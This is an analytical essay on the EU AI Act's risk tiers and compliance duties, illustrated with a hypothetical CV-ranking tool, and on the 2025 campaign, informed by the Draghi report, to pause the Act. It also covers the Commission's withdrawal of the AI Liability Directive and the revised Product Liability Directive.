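# The EU's competitiveness turn and the pressure to loosen the AI Act

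## How the AI Act regulates by risk, and the reasons given for it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a small number of uses, sets conditions on some others and leaves most AI alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states sit, changed the draft and adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. A regulation binds companies and authorities in every member state without first being written into national law. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and within weeks it was part of an argument over whether digital rules hold back Europe's economy. The EU amended it in 2026, and the 2024 text is the baseline for judging how much changed.

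The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has 113 articles, which set out the legal duties, and a long preamble of numbered "recitals", which give the legislators' reasons. It mainly regulates AI systems, meaning software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It does not cover programs that only execute rules people wrote for them, military and national-security uses, or systems built solely for scientific research. For the systems it covers, recital 26 sets out what the legislators call a risk-based approach, in which duties depend on "the intensity and scope of the risks" a system can create.

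### The levels

Article 5 bans eight practices. Nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans social scoring, where rating people's behaviour or character leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. It bans predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, building face databases by scraping images from the internet or CCTV, recognising emotions at work or school (except for medical or safety reasons), and using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation. The eighth ban, on live facial recognition by police in public places, has substantial exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and certain crime victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and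 to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a judge or independent authority must authorise each use.

The next category, high-risk systems, takes up most of the Act. The provider, which develops the system, may put it on the market only after meeting requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, has fewer duties.

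Another set of rules deals with deception and applies whether or not a system is high-risk. People must be told that they are dealing with a machine unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form other software can detect, such as a watermark. Organisations must label any deepfakes they make. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

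Most AI systems fall into none of these categories. Their providers and deployers need only make sure that staff know enough about AI to handle it, though authorities can still act against any system that turns out to be dangerous.

General-purpose AI models do not fit this scheme. The same large language model can write a poem or screen a loan application, so its risk cannot be judged from a single use. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, Parliament and Council added a separate chapter to the Commission's draft that grades such models by capability. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk".

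The systemic-risk label applies to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The legislators used training computation as a proxy for capability, so the law presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must then notify the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. If the model keeps the label, the provider must run evaluations that include adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Recital 110 gives examples of the risks the legislators had in mind, including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and loss of human control.

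### Two routes into the high-risk class

Annex I lists existing EU safety laws for goods such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. Under the Annex I route, an AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law already requires an outside body to check the product before sale. A connected toy that its maker may lawfully certify alone is therefore not high-risk under this route, even if it contains AI. The Act affects cars, aircraft, trains and ships indirectly, because the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under those sectors' own laws.

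The Annex III route classifies stand-alone systems by their purpose. It lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and democratic processes. A listed system is exempt from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk because it only does a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has finished, checks past decisions for inconsistencies, or prepares material for a later assessment. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

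The European Parliament and Council staggered the dates on which the Act's rules would apply. The bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Most other rules, including those for Annex III systems, were to follow on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems on 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendment postponed both dates for high-risk systems.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

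Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job candidates from their applications. Recruitment and selection are on the Annex III list, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks could cover a program that only spots duplicate applications, but not the ranking tool, because its rankings influence who gets an interview and because evaluating people from their personal data is profiling.

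A system's risk classification depends on the purpose its provider gives it in the provider's own documentation, according to the European Commission's help desk for the Act. As a result, an employer that repurposes a general chatbot to rank applicants may itself become the provider under Article 25 and take on a provider's obligations.

The provider's work begins with risk management (Article 9). The provider must identify the harms the tool could foreseeably cause in normal use and under predictable misuse. For example, the tool might mark down career breaks, which would disadvantage mothers, or a hurried recruiter might reject everyone below a cut-off without opening a file. The provider removes what risks it can through design, adds controls or warnings for the rest, and must be able to judge the remaining risk acceptable. It tests the tool before sale against metrics and thresholds chosen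 in advance.

The obvious data for training a hiring system are past hiring decisions, which reflect past discrimination. Article 10 requires the provider to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and to look for bias and correct it. To find and correct bias, the provider may in exceptional cases process sensitive data such as ethnic origin if no other data will work, but must delete them afterwards.

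The provider must also draw up technical documentation before sale, showing how the tool meets each requirement (Article 11), and keep it for ten years. Small firms may use a simplified form. The tool must log events automatically (Article 12). The provider must give the employer instructions that cover how accurate the tool is, when its use becomes risky and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups (Article 13).

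Article 14 requires the tool to be designed so that a person can effectively oversee it. The recruiter must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse a ranking, and stop the system, and must stay aware of the temptation to defer to it. Article 15 requires the tool to be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. For a ranking tool, that would include resisting hidden text that applicants plant in a CV to raise their score.

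The company then carries out its own conformity assessment to check that it has done all this. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can require an outside inspector, known as a notified body. The company signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking also used on toys and kettles, and registers the tool in the EU's public database. If the tool is substantially modified, it must be assessed again. After the sale, the company must keep monitoring the tool's performance and fix or withdraw it if it falls short.

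The employer must follow the instructions, put a trained person with real authority in charge of oversight, and ensure that any data it enters are relevant and representative. It must keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities. It must tell applicants that it is using the tool, and inform staff and their representatives before using such a system on them. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation if the decision was based mainly on the tool's output. Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and public authorities must register their use.

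### What harmonised standards do

The Act's requirements for "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data are too vague for an engineer to test. The legislators left the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A standard for the recruitment tool could specify which error rates to compare between men and women, how large the test sample must be and what to record. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity. It is then treated as complying with the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

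Without a harmonised standard, the provider must work out its own method and document why it is good enough, with no assurance that a regulator will agree. The ranking tool would go through the same self-assessment either way, but its provider would be much less sure whether it had passed. For some companies the procedure changes too. A maker of biometric systems that could otherwise have done its own assessment must go to a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside check if they apply harmonised standards in full, but a product containing high-risk AI keeps that option only if standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, also cover the AI requirements. The late arrival of the standards therefore caused expense and doubt as well as leaving companies without guidance, and it later became a ground for delaying the duties themselves.

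### The reasons for the design, and the objections

The European Commission argues for checking AI systems before sale, rather than relying on courts to punish bad ones afterwards, because it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged. A job applicant ranked 180th, for example, sees only a rejection. She cannot compare herself with the 179 people ranked above her, and by the time anyone does, the job is gone. The Act leaves compensation for harm to other laws and requires providers to look for such problems before sale and keep records that others can inspect.

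Critics object that the classes rest on types of use and not on measured harm. A carefully built ranking tool carries the same duties as a careless one, even if neither has hurt anybody. Defenders reply that measuring harm requires the logs and tests that the Act itself mandates, so regulators who waited for measurements first would wait indefinitely. The Commission can also add uses to Annex III, and harm already done is one of the criteria it considers. This is a fair answer to the charge of guesswork, but adding a use is easier than removing one. Within the Annex's eight areas, the Commission may add a use whose risk equals that of one already listed. To remove a use, it must find that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that the deletion would not reduce protection, so a use that is merely less harmful than legislators feared stays on the list.

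The second justification is that duties should be proportionate to risk, so the maker of a spam filter should not have to meet the requirements for a border-control system. That depends on companies knowing which class they are in, which is not always clear. A tool that summarises CVs, for example, could be seen as merely preparing the recruiter's assessment or as steering it by what it leaves out. A provider that guesses high pays for checks it did not need, and one that guesses low risks a fine. Defenders point to the written exemptions and to guidelines with worked examples, which the Act required from the Commission within 18 months. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) help by confirming that only a subset of regulated products containing AI is high-risk. But they were still a draft in May 2026, about three months after the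 deadline for the final version. I think the objection that the classes are unclear is strongest for small firms without lawyers.

The legislators also wanted one rulebook instead of 27. According to Recital 3, some member states were already exploring rules of their own, and a company selling across the EU would have had to satisfy each of them. Companies object that the new rulebook came on top of older ones. A medical device with AI in it must satisfy both device law and the AI Act, and the recruitment tool must also satisfy data-protection law. The reason given in Recital 64 for applying both product law and the Act is that the older product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI. The Act lets manufacturers combine the two sets of checks into one assessment and one technical file, which saves paperwork, but they still have to meet every requirement of both laws. The rulebook is also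 not fully uniform across the EU, because national labour law continues to apply and national authorities do most of the enforcing.

The last argument is that people and companies will use more AI if they have grounds to rely on it. The recitals state this several times without offering evidence, and compliance costs could slow uptake by more than trust speeds it up. Trust could plausibly increase uptake, at least among business customers. An employer cannot inspect a ranking model, but declared accuracy figures and proper instructions let it compare products it could not otherwise assess. It is less clear how far the employer should believe those figures when the seller has assessed its own product. Recital 125 defends self-assessment as a starting point on the grounds that outside certifiers had little experience with risks of this kind, and Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside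 checks to the other Annex III systems later.

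## Draghi's report and the calls to pause the Act

In September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former Italian prime minister, to report on how the EU could stay competitive. The report, which the Commission describes as his personal vision, came out on 9 September 2024, less than six weeks after the AI Act entered into force. Part A sets out a strategy, and Part B covers individual industries and policies in detail.

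### What Draghi blamed

Draghi's main concern in the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) is labour productivity, or output per hour worked. It rose in the EU from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, then fell below 80%. He traces the decline to the internet, because Europe created few large technology companies and was slow to spread digital tools through the rest of its economy. Outside the main technology sectors, productivity grew by 0.6% a year in the EU and 0.8% in the US between 2000 and 2019. Draghi treats that difference as close to zero because the European sample left out faster-growing member states.

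Draghi fears that Europe will fall behind again with AI. Since 2017, American developers have produced about 70% of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. American firms attract 61% of global funding for AI start-ups, Chinese firms 17% and EU firms 6%.

Draghi describes regulation as one of several obstacles to the growth of young technology firms. He counts around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, an average of ten per member state. He argues that many of these laws dictate business practices in advance to prevent potential risks, and that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply. His example from the AI Act is the computing threshold above which general-purpose models face extra duties. He later asked the EU to pause a different part of the Act, the high-risk rules.

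Draghi also objects to the Act's overlap with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He gives this overlap as an example of burdens that can hurt competitiveness (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). For instance, a firm that checks a hiring tool for ethnic bias must meet both the AI Act's and the GDPR's conditions for using sensitive data. The GDPR also lets member states set their own rules in 15 areas, and Germany alone has 16 data-protection authorities. Draghi calls the ambitions of both laws commendable, but warns that companies unsure of their legal position could miss out on early AI innovations.

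Draghi was blunter in person than in his report. "We are killing our companies", he said of the EU's privacy and AI legislation, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2024). He also said that EU productivity would be slightly better than America's if the high-tech sector were excluded. The report's growth figures support that claim only for 2013 to 2019.

Most of Part A deals with other causes. A start-up that wants to sell across the EU faces different company, insolvency and tax rules in each country. Draghi thinks this explains much of the shortage of venture capital, because firms with less room to grow ask for less money. EU funds raise 5% of the world's venture capital, while US funds raise 52%. Of the 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the US. Savings are also harder for companies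 to draw on. Pension funds hold assets worth 32% of GDP in the EU and 142% in the US. European companies pay two to three times the American price for electricity and four to five times the American price for gas.

Draghi's proposals include more public computing power for AI start-ups, a single EU legal form for innovative companies, deeper capital markets and a doubled budget for the EU's research programme. On regulation, he wants the Commission to stress-test existing law before proposing more, cut reporting duties by 25% (and by up to 50% for small firms), and exempt small firms from rules that only large ones can follow. For AI, he proposes simpler and more uniform GDPR rules, an end to overlaps with the AI Act, and a fast review of AI-related laws every three years or so, but not a pause of the Act. He also wants member states to coordinate their "sandboxes", in which companies try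 out new products under a regulator's supervision.

### From the diagnosis to the AI Act

Companies and governments nevertheless used the report to argue for loosening the Act. That argument holds only if Europe lags because of technology, regulation is a material cause of the lag, the AI Act adds to it, and loosening the Act would reduce the lag.

The link between technology and the productivity gap is well supported. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, accepted the link two days after the report appeared, although it found Draghi's recommendations less convincing. Removing a sector from the statistics shows where Europe fell behind, but not whether the cause was regulation, money, market size or something else.

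The best evidence that digital regulation has slowed companies comes from the GDPR. Draghi cites a 2024 study by Mert Demirer and colleagues, who compared EU firms with similar American ones after the law took effect. Demirer and colleagues found that the EU firms stored 26% less data and processed 15% less, and estimated that compliance raised the cost of data by up to 24% in software and by an average of 18% in other sectors. These effects are substantial, but the study does not value the privacy people gained or show how much of the productivity gap the law explains.

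Draghi's comparison of EU and US lawmaking is weaker evidence. He writes that the EU passed around 13,000 acts between 2019 and 2024, while the US Congress enacted about 3,500 pieces of legislation and passed 2,000 resolutions. Only 515 of the EU acts were ordinary legislation, and thousands were technical measures that implement other laws. The American figure leaves out rules made by federal agencies and the states. Draghi cautions that the two legal systems are hard to compare.

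Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that regulation does not explain the gap. She blames Europe's fragmented digital market, its shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and its weaker record of attracting foreign talent. The timing supports her argument, because productivity began to diverge in the mid-1990s, long before the GDPR began to apply in 2018 and the first AI Act rules in February 2025.

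The best reply to Bradford is that the causes she names are hard to separate from regulation. A fragmented market is largely one with too many different rules. A compliance bill that a rich American company barely notices could also bankrupt a start-up with little capital and a small home market. And even if regulation did not cause Europe to fall behind on the internet, new rules could still make it fall behind on AI. This reply is persuasive as a warning about the future, but it is also partly an argument for uniform rules, which the AI Act was meant to provide.

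The claim that the AI Act is widening the gap has to be a forecast, because none of the Act's obligations applied to companies when Draghi published his report, and the high-risk duties still did not apply when the campaign for a pause peaked in mid-2025. Companies can react to a law in advance by dropping a product or launching it elsewhere first. How many would do so depends largely on how much they expect compliance to cost.

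### What compliance might cost

In the 2021 impact assessment for its original proposal, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, which it assumed would cost about €170,000. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's cost. The deployer would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

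The supporting study, co-written by Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), gave a higher figure of about €29,000 per system, or 17%. It assumed that a company did none of the required work already, while the Commission assumed that companies would do some of it anyway. The study also estimated that a quality management system, the set of procedures a provider must have for keeping its products compliant, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to build from scratch and about €71,000 a year to maintain.

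Large manufacturers usually have such procedures in place and can spread the cost over many products. For a start-up with a single €170,000 product, setting up the procedures could cost more than the product. The Act lets providers scale the procedures to their size, but the fixed cost remains, so small firms have the strongest grounds for complaint.

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Renda and two of his co-authors replied that the 17% figure was a ceiling for high-risk systems whose makers started from nothing, and that it made no sense to apply it to AI investment in general. They were right, since the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

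Both sides were estimating the cost of complying with a draft, and Parliament and the Council later added duties to it. Both also assumed that a provider would know what it had to do. In its late 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the European Commission conceded that delays in standards, guidance and the appointment of authorities risked "significantly increasing the compliance costs". The 2021 figures may therefore be too low for a company that has to prepare without standards.

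Surveys of why companies don't use AI partly support both sides of the debate. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Firms that had considered AI and decided against it most often cited a lack of expertise, though many also mentioned uncertainty about the law. In a 2025 survey by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, about half of companies named legal obstacles and about as many named missing technical know-how. These answers do not show how much the AI Act itself matters, since a manager worried about "the law" may be thinking of privacy, copyright or liability. They do suggest that legal doubt is an obstacle, and that without it many companies would still lack the staff to use AI.

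It is harder still to show that loosening the Act would close the gap with the US. The Act applies to anyone who sells a covered system in the EU, so American providers face the same duties there. European firms can answer that the EU is their home market, while an American rival can grow at home first and comply with the Act once it has more money. That is a real disadvantage for a start-up selling hiring software or diagnostic tools, but it does little to explain why Europe builds so few frontier models. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, a speech given a year after his report, Draghi (2025) said that the US had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three. Training such models takes computing power and capital on a scale that relief from the high-risk rules would not supply.

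Even some advocates of a more competitive Europe emphasise problems other than the Act. *Competitiveness the European Way* (2026), from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German foundation close to the pro-market Free Democrats, treats the problem Draghi diagnosed as one of implementation and scale. The strongest argument for loosening the Act is therefore that it would spare small firms unnecessary costs; the argument that it would help Europe catch up with the US is much weaker.

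### The campaign for a pause

Some critics of the Act said its rules were wrong, which would be a reason to change or repeal them. Others said companies could not yet follow the rules because the standards and guidance were late. That is a reason to delay the rules until those documents exist, but not to change what the law requires.

Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, put both complaints into one set of proposals that June. According to *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application*, a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, the Polish-led plan would have paused the Act for as long as technical standards were missing. Regardless of the standards, it would also have widened the exemptions for small and medium-sized firms, waived outside checks for some simple systems, and created a forum to keep the EU's digital laws consistent.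 Pinsent Masons, another law firm, pointed to a precedent for the pause in the "stop the clock" law that the EU had just used to delay its rules on companies' sustainability reporting. Press reports put Czechia among the governments open to a delay, and Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, publicly asked for one in June.

On 3 July 2025 the heads of large European companies joined the calls for a pause in an open letter to von der Leyen and three other commissioners. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the American venture-capital firm General Catalyst, published the letter. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* counted 46 signatories at the time, and the version on the initiative's website now has 58. The signatories come from AI developers such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, industrial firms such as Airbus,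 ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Philips, and companies that would mostly use AI, such as BNP Paribas, Carrefour and Lufthansa. Several start-up and industry associations also signed.

The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the high-risk rules due in August 2026 and on the rules for general-purpose models. The latter were due to apply within a month, but the Commission had still not released the code of practice meant to explain them. The signatories wanted the time for "reasonable implementation by companies" and for "further simplification of the new rules". The second aim assumes that the rules themselves should change, which explains why the companies wanted a fixed two years. If they had only needed time to prepare, the pause could have ended once the standards were out and companies had had time to apply them.

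The Commission turned them down the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be "no grace period" and "no pause", because the Act had set its deadlines in law. The Commission rejected the argument that the rules were wrong, but it left open a delay if companies were unable to follow them. A month earlier, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025), it had said it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed to comply were not ready in time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said she would decide by the end of August and, as heise online reported, would consider a delay only if the code of practice was late. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was ruling out a general grace period "at this stage".

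Civil-society groups, including the digital-rights network EDRi, wrote to the Commission the following week, urging it not to delay or reopen the Act in the name of simplification. They were concerned about the people AI is used on, whom the companies' letter hardly mentioned. Delaying the high-risk rules by two years would have left the maker of a hiring tool with no duty under the Act to look for bias in its data during that time. Discrimination and data-protection law would still have applied, but a rejected applicant would have had fewer records with which to prove a breach. Defenders of a delay could answer that checks don't protect anyone if nobody knows how to carry them out. That argument works for requirements whose meaning depends on a missing standard, but it is less convincing for duties that are already clear, such as telling applicants that an employer is using the tool.

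The Commission published the code of practice on 10 July, a week after the letter, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August. Even Draghi said in his speech of 16 September 2025 that the early bans had caused no major complications, and that the code and the Commission's guidelines had clarified developers' responsibilities. The complaint about readiness had largely been met for general-purpose models without a pause.

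Draghi wanted the EU to pause the next stage, the high-risk rules, "until we better understand the drawbacks". Unlike the companies, he proposed no end date. His test is also hard to apply, because many of a rule's drawbacks appear only when companies start to follow it, although sandbox trials could reveal some of them earlier. He also called for enforcement based on after-the-fact assessment of what models can do and what risks they have demonstrated. That would mean redesigning the high-risk rules, not just pausing them, because they require checks before sale.

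*Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act* (Nugent, 2025) reported the speech as support for the growing movement to "stop the clock". Draghi spent only a few sentences on the Act. He began his criticism of digital laws with the GDPR, calling for its "radical simplification", and he said that Europe's move to a high-tech economy would stall unless energy prices came closer to American levels. But his request for a pause was specific, cost governments no money and came from the man who wrote the EU's own economic strategy. The deadline for the high-risk rules was also approaching with the standards still unfinished, and unfinished standards were the only grounds on which the Commission had said it might agree to a delay.

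## The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

Almost five months before the companies' letter, the Commission had already given up on a second AI law, the AI Liability Directive. Proposed in September 2022, it would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. Unlike a regulation, a directive takes effect through laws that each member state passes. This one never reached that stage, so withdrawing it removed no existing protection.

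### The problem of proof

Someone who seeks compensation from a company with which she has no contract must usually prove that the company was at fault, that she suffered damage, and that the fault caused the damage. She can normally show the damage. The European Commission argued in its explanatory memorandum to the *AI Liability Directive* (2022) that the complexity and opacity of AI can make fault and causation prohibitively expensive to prove, and that some victims would not sue.

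When an AI system is involved in the damage, causation has two parts. The company's fault must have affected the system's output, and the output must have caused the damage. The directive would have made the first part easier to prove, but the victim would still have had to prove the second.

The proposal aimed to help victims establish fault by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about a specific high-risk system suspected of causing damage. The AI Act requires companies to keep records on such systems but gives victims no right to see them. A person who had not yet sued could apply for an order if the provider or deployer had refused her request for the evidence and she had enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court had to protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the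 breach that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant disproved it.

The other tool was a rebuttable presumption of causality, meaning that the court would assume the link between fault and output unless the defendant disproved it. The claimant had to show that:

- the defendant had breached a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred (or the court had presumed a breach after a refusal to disclose);
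- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output;
- the output had given rise to the damage.

Failing to file paperwork with an authority would not have triggered the presumption in an injury case, because the filing duty does not directly protect anyone from injury. Only certain breaches of the AI Act counted against the provider of a high-risk system, such as poor training data, inadequate human oversight or insufficient accuracy. A defendant could also block the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

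### The rejected applicant in court

Suppose the hiring tool marked the applicant down for a career break and ranked her 180th. Without the directive, she has to find out how the tool treated her, then show that its maker or the employer did something wrong and that this affected her rank. EU equality law already helps her against the employer, which must disprove discrimination once she establishes facts that suggest it. But she still has to get those facts, and a claim against the software company would normally depend on ordinary fault rules.

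With the directive, she could have asked both companies for the tool's test results, data documentation and logs, and gone to court if they refused. Suppose the documents showed that the provider had never checked its data for bias. She could then argue that this breach probably affected her rank, and the court would presume that it had. The provider might rebut the presumption by running her application again without the career break and getting the same result. She would still have to prove that the rank led to her rejection, and whether losing a chance at a job counted as damage would depend on national law.

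Her claim could also have failed because Recital 15 of the proposal excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system had only supplied information or advice. If the employer automatically rejected everyone below a cut-off, the directive would have applied. If a recruiter looked at the ranking and then chose whom to interview, the employer could have said that a person made the decision. Yet a 2022 explanation of the proposal on EUbusiness included recruitment among its examples.

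Cristina Frattone's *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the recital "watered down significantly" the directive's impact, because people often defer to a system's recommendation. She thinks courts could have closed this gap by drawing on the EU Court of Justice's *Schufa* judgment on profiling and treating a decision substantially shaped by AI as more than a human assessment. That reading is reasonable, but an applicant would first have had to argue it in court.

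### What the Product Liability Directive covers instead

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive together with a revision of the EU's product liability law, but only the revision became law. Under the new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, a Covington client briefing (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), explains that products now include AI and other software. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale while the product is under their control, for instance from failing to provide a security update.

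The Product Liability Directive has its own rules on disclosure and proof. A court may presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or presume causation if the damage is typical of the defect. If a case remains excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. This is better for a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software than what the AI Liability Directive offered, because she does not have to prove fault.

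The revised Product Liability Directive does not help a job applicant rejected by an employer's AI software. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless the property is used only for business, and the loss or corruption of data. Recital 24 states that purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. The employer is also the wrong defendant, since using software does not make a company its manufacturer. The AI Liability Directive, by contrast, would have covered any type of damage recognised by national law and any type of victim, and it would have applied to deployers as well as providers.

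Manufacturers also have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. Member states may remove this defence, as Finland plans to, but most of those that have passed or drafted laws have kept it. Frattone points out that when the defence succeeds, victims may have to rely on national fault rules, where the AI Liability Directive would have helped them. That help might have been modest, because it is also hard to blame a company for missing a defect that nobody could have found.

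Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, and another twelve states as having drafts. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which the government published on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026), so at least four states have finished. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

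### How the proposal was withdrawn

The AI Liability Directive made little progress after 2022. Parliament and the Council put off substantial work on it until they had finished the AI Act, and member states' diplomats were indifferent to the directive, according to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, an account from the law firm Bird & Bird. In July 2024 the Commission sent both institutions a new version that matched the final Act and gave deployers more responsibility. Axel Voss, a centre-right German member of the European Parliament, worried about overlap with the new product liability rules but thought those rules left enough gaps to justify going ahead.

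On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme. It cited "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would consider whether to make another proposal or try a different approach.

US Vice President JD Vance had attacked European technology regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris the same day. He said restricting AI would mean "paralysing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in ...". Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) reported that he also objected to foreign governments "tightening screws" on American technology companies.

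The European Parliament was divided. Voss told the IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals, that the Commission had caved in to technology companies that were "terrified" of being held accountable. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, called the withdrawal a setback for Europe's influence on AI governance. But in the internal market committee, the liberals, the far-right Patriots and Voss's own centre-right group rejected the proposed directive in an opinion published on 24 February.

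The Commission formally withdrew the proposed directive on 6 October 2025. On 3 December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to take legal action, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*. Frattone had predicted that the Court of Justice would probably uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission failed to justify it adequately.

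### Why the Commission gave up

Vance's speech probably did not cause the withdrawal, because the Commission published its programme that evening (Agence Europe, *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive*, 2025) and would have had to change its plans within hours. American pressure before the summit could still have played a part. But the same programme also dropped proposals on electronic privacy and rail passenger rights, and Washington had no obvious interest in the latter. The European consumer organisation BEUC lamented both decisions in *EU Commission work plan scraps key consumer-relevant files* (2025).

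There is better evidence that the proposal had stalled. A week after the announcement, a Commission official, Ioana Mazilescu, told the internal market committee that the main reason for the withdrawal was the difficulty of the file (Sasdelli). But this does not explain the timing. The member states had been indifferent for more than two years, and the Commission had updated the text only seven months earlier. Parliament and the Council had also not tried and failed to negotiate a compromise.

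The Commission's priorities had changed. After Draghi's report, it promised to simplify digital law and presented its 2025 programme as a way to cut administrative burdens. Von der Leyen told the Paris summit that "we have to cut red tape". The most likely explanation is that the competitiveness agenda made the Commission unwilling to keep fighting for a proposal that few governments wanted. Voss may be right that industry lobbying contributed, but he offered no direct evidence.

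### Was the directive needed?

Members of Parliament who welcomed the withdrawal called the proposal "unnecessary and premature". The AI Act already required companies to prevent harm, and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered software. Neither law had been tested in practice, so legislators could not know what gaps would remain. Otto Lindholm, a lawyer at the firm Dottir, told the IAPP that companies already faced too many vague and overlapping laws. The directive would have added no safety duties, but it could have raised companies' legal and insurance costs by making lawsuits easier, including the cost of defending against weak claims.

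Voss replied that the critics had misunderstood the directive, which was meant to deal with harm that the Act had failed to prevent. A regulator can fine the maker of a biased hiring tool without the applicant receiving anything. The prospect of damages would also give companies another reason to obey the Act, especially where regulators have little time to check. This answers the criticism that the directive was redundant, though much less so for physical injury than for discrimination and purely financial loss.

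Defenders of the directive also argued that one set of rules would be cheaper for companies than 27. The European Commission had estimated that harmonisation would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. It warned that member states would otherwise write their own AI liability rules, citing plans in Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal. But the directive would not have created a single set of rules, because it left the definitions of fault and damage to national law and let member states keep rules more favourable to victims. Companies would still have needed lawyers in each country, which is why Frattone concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses.

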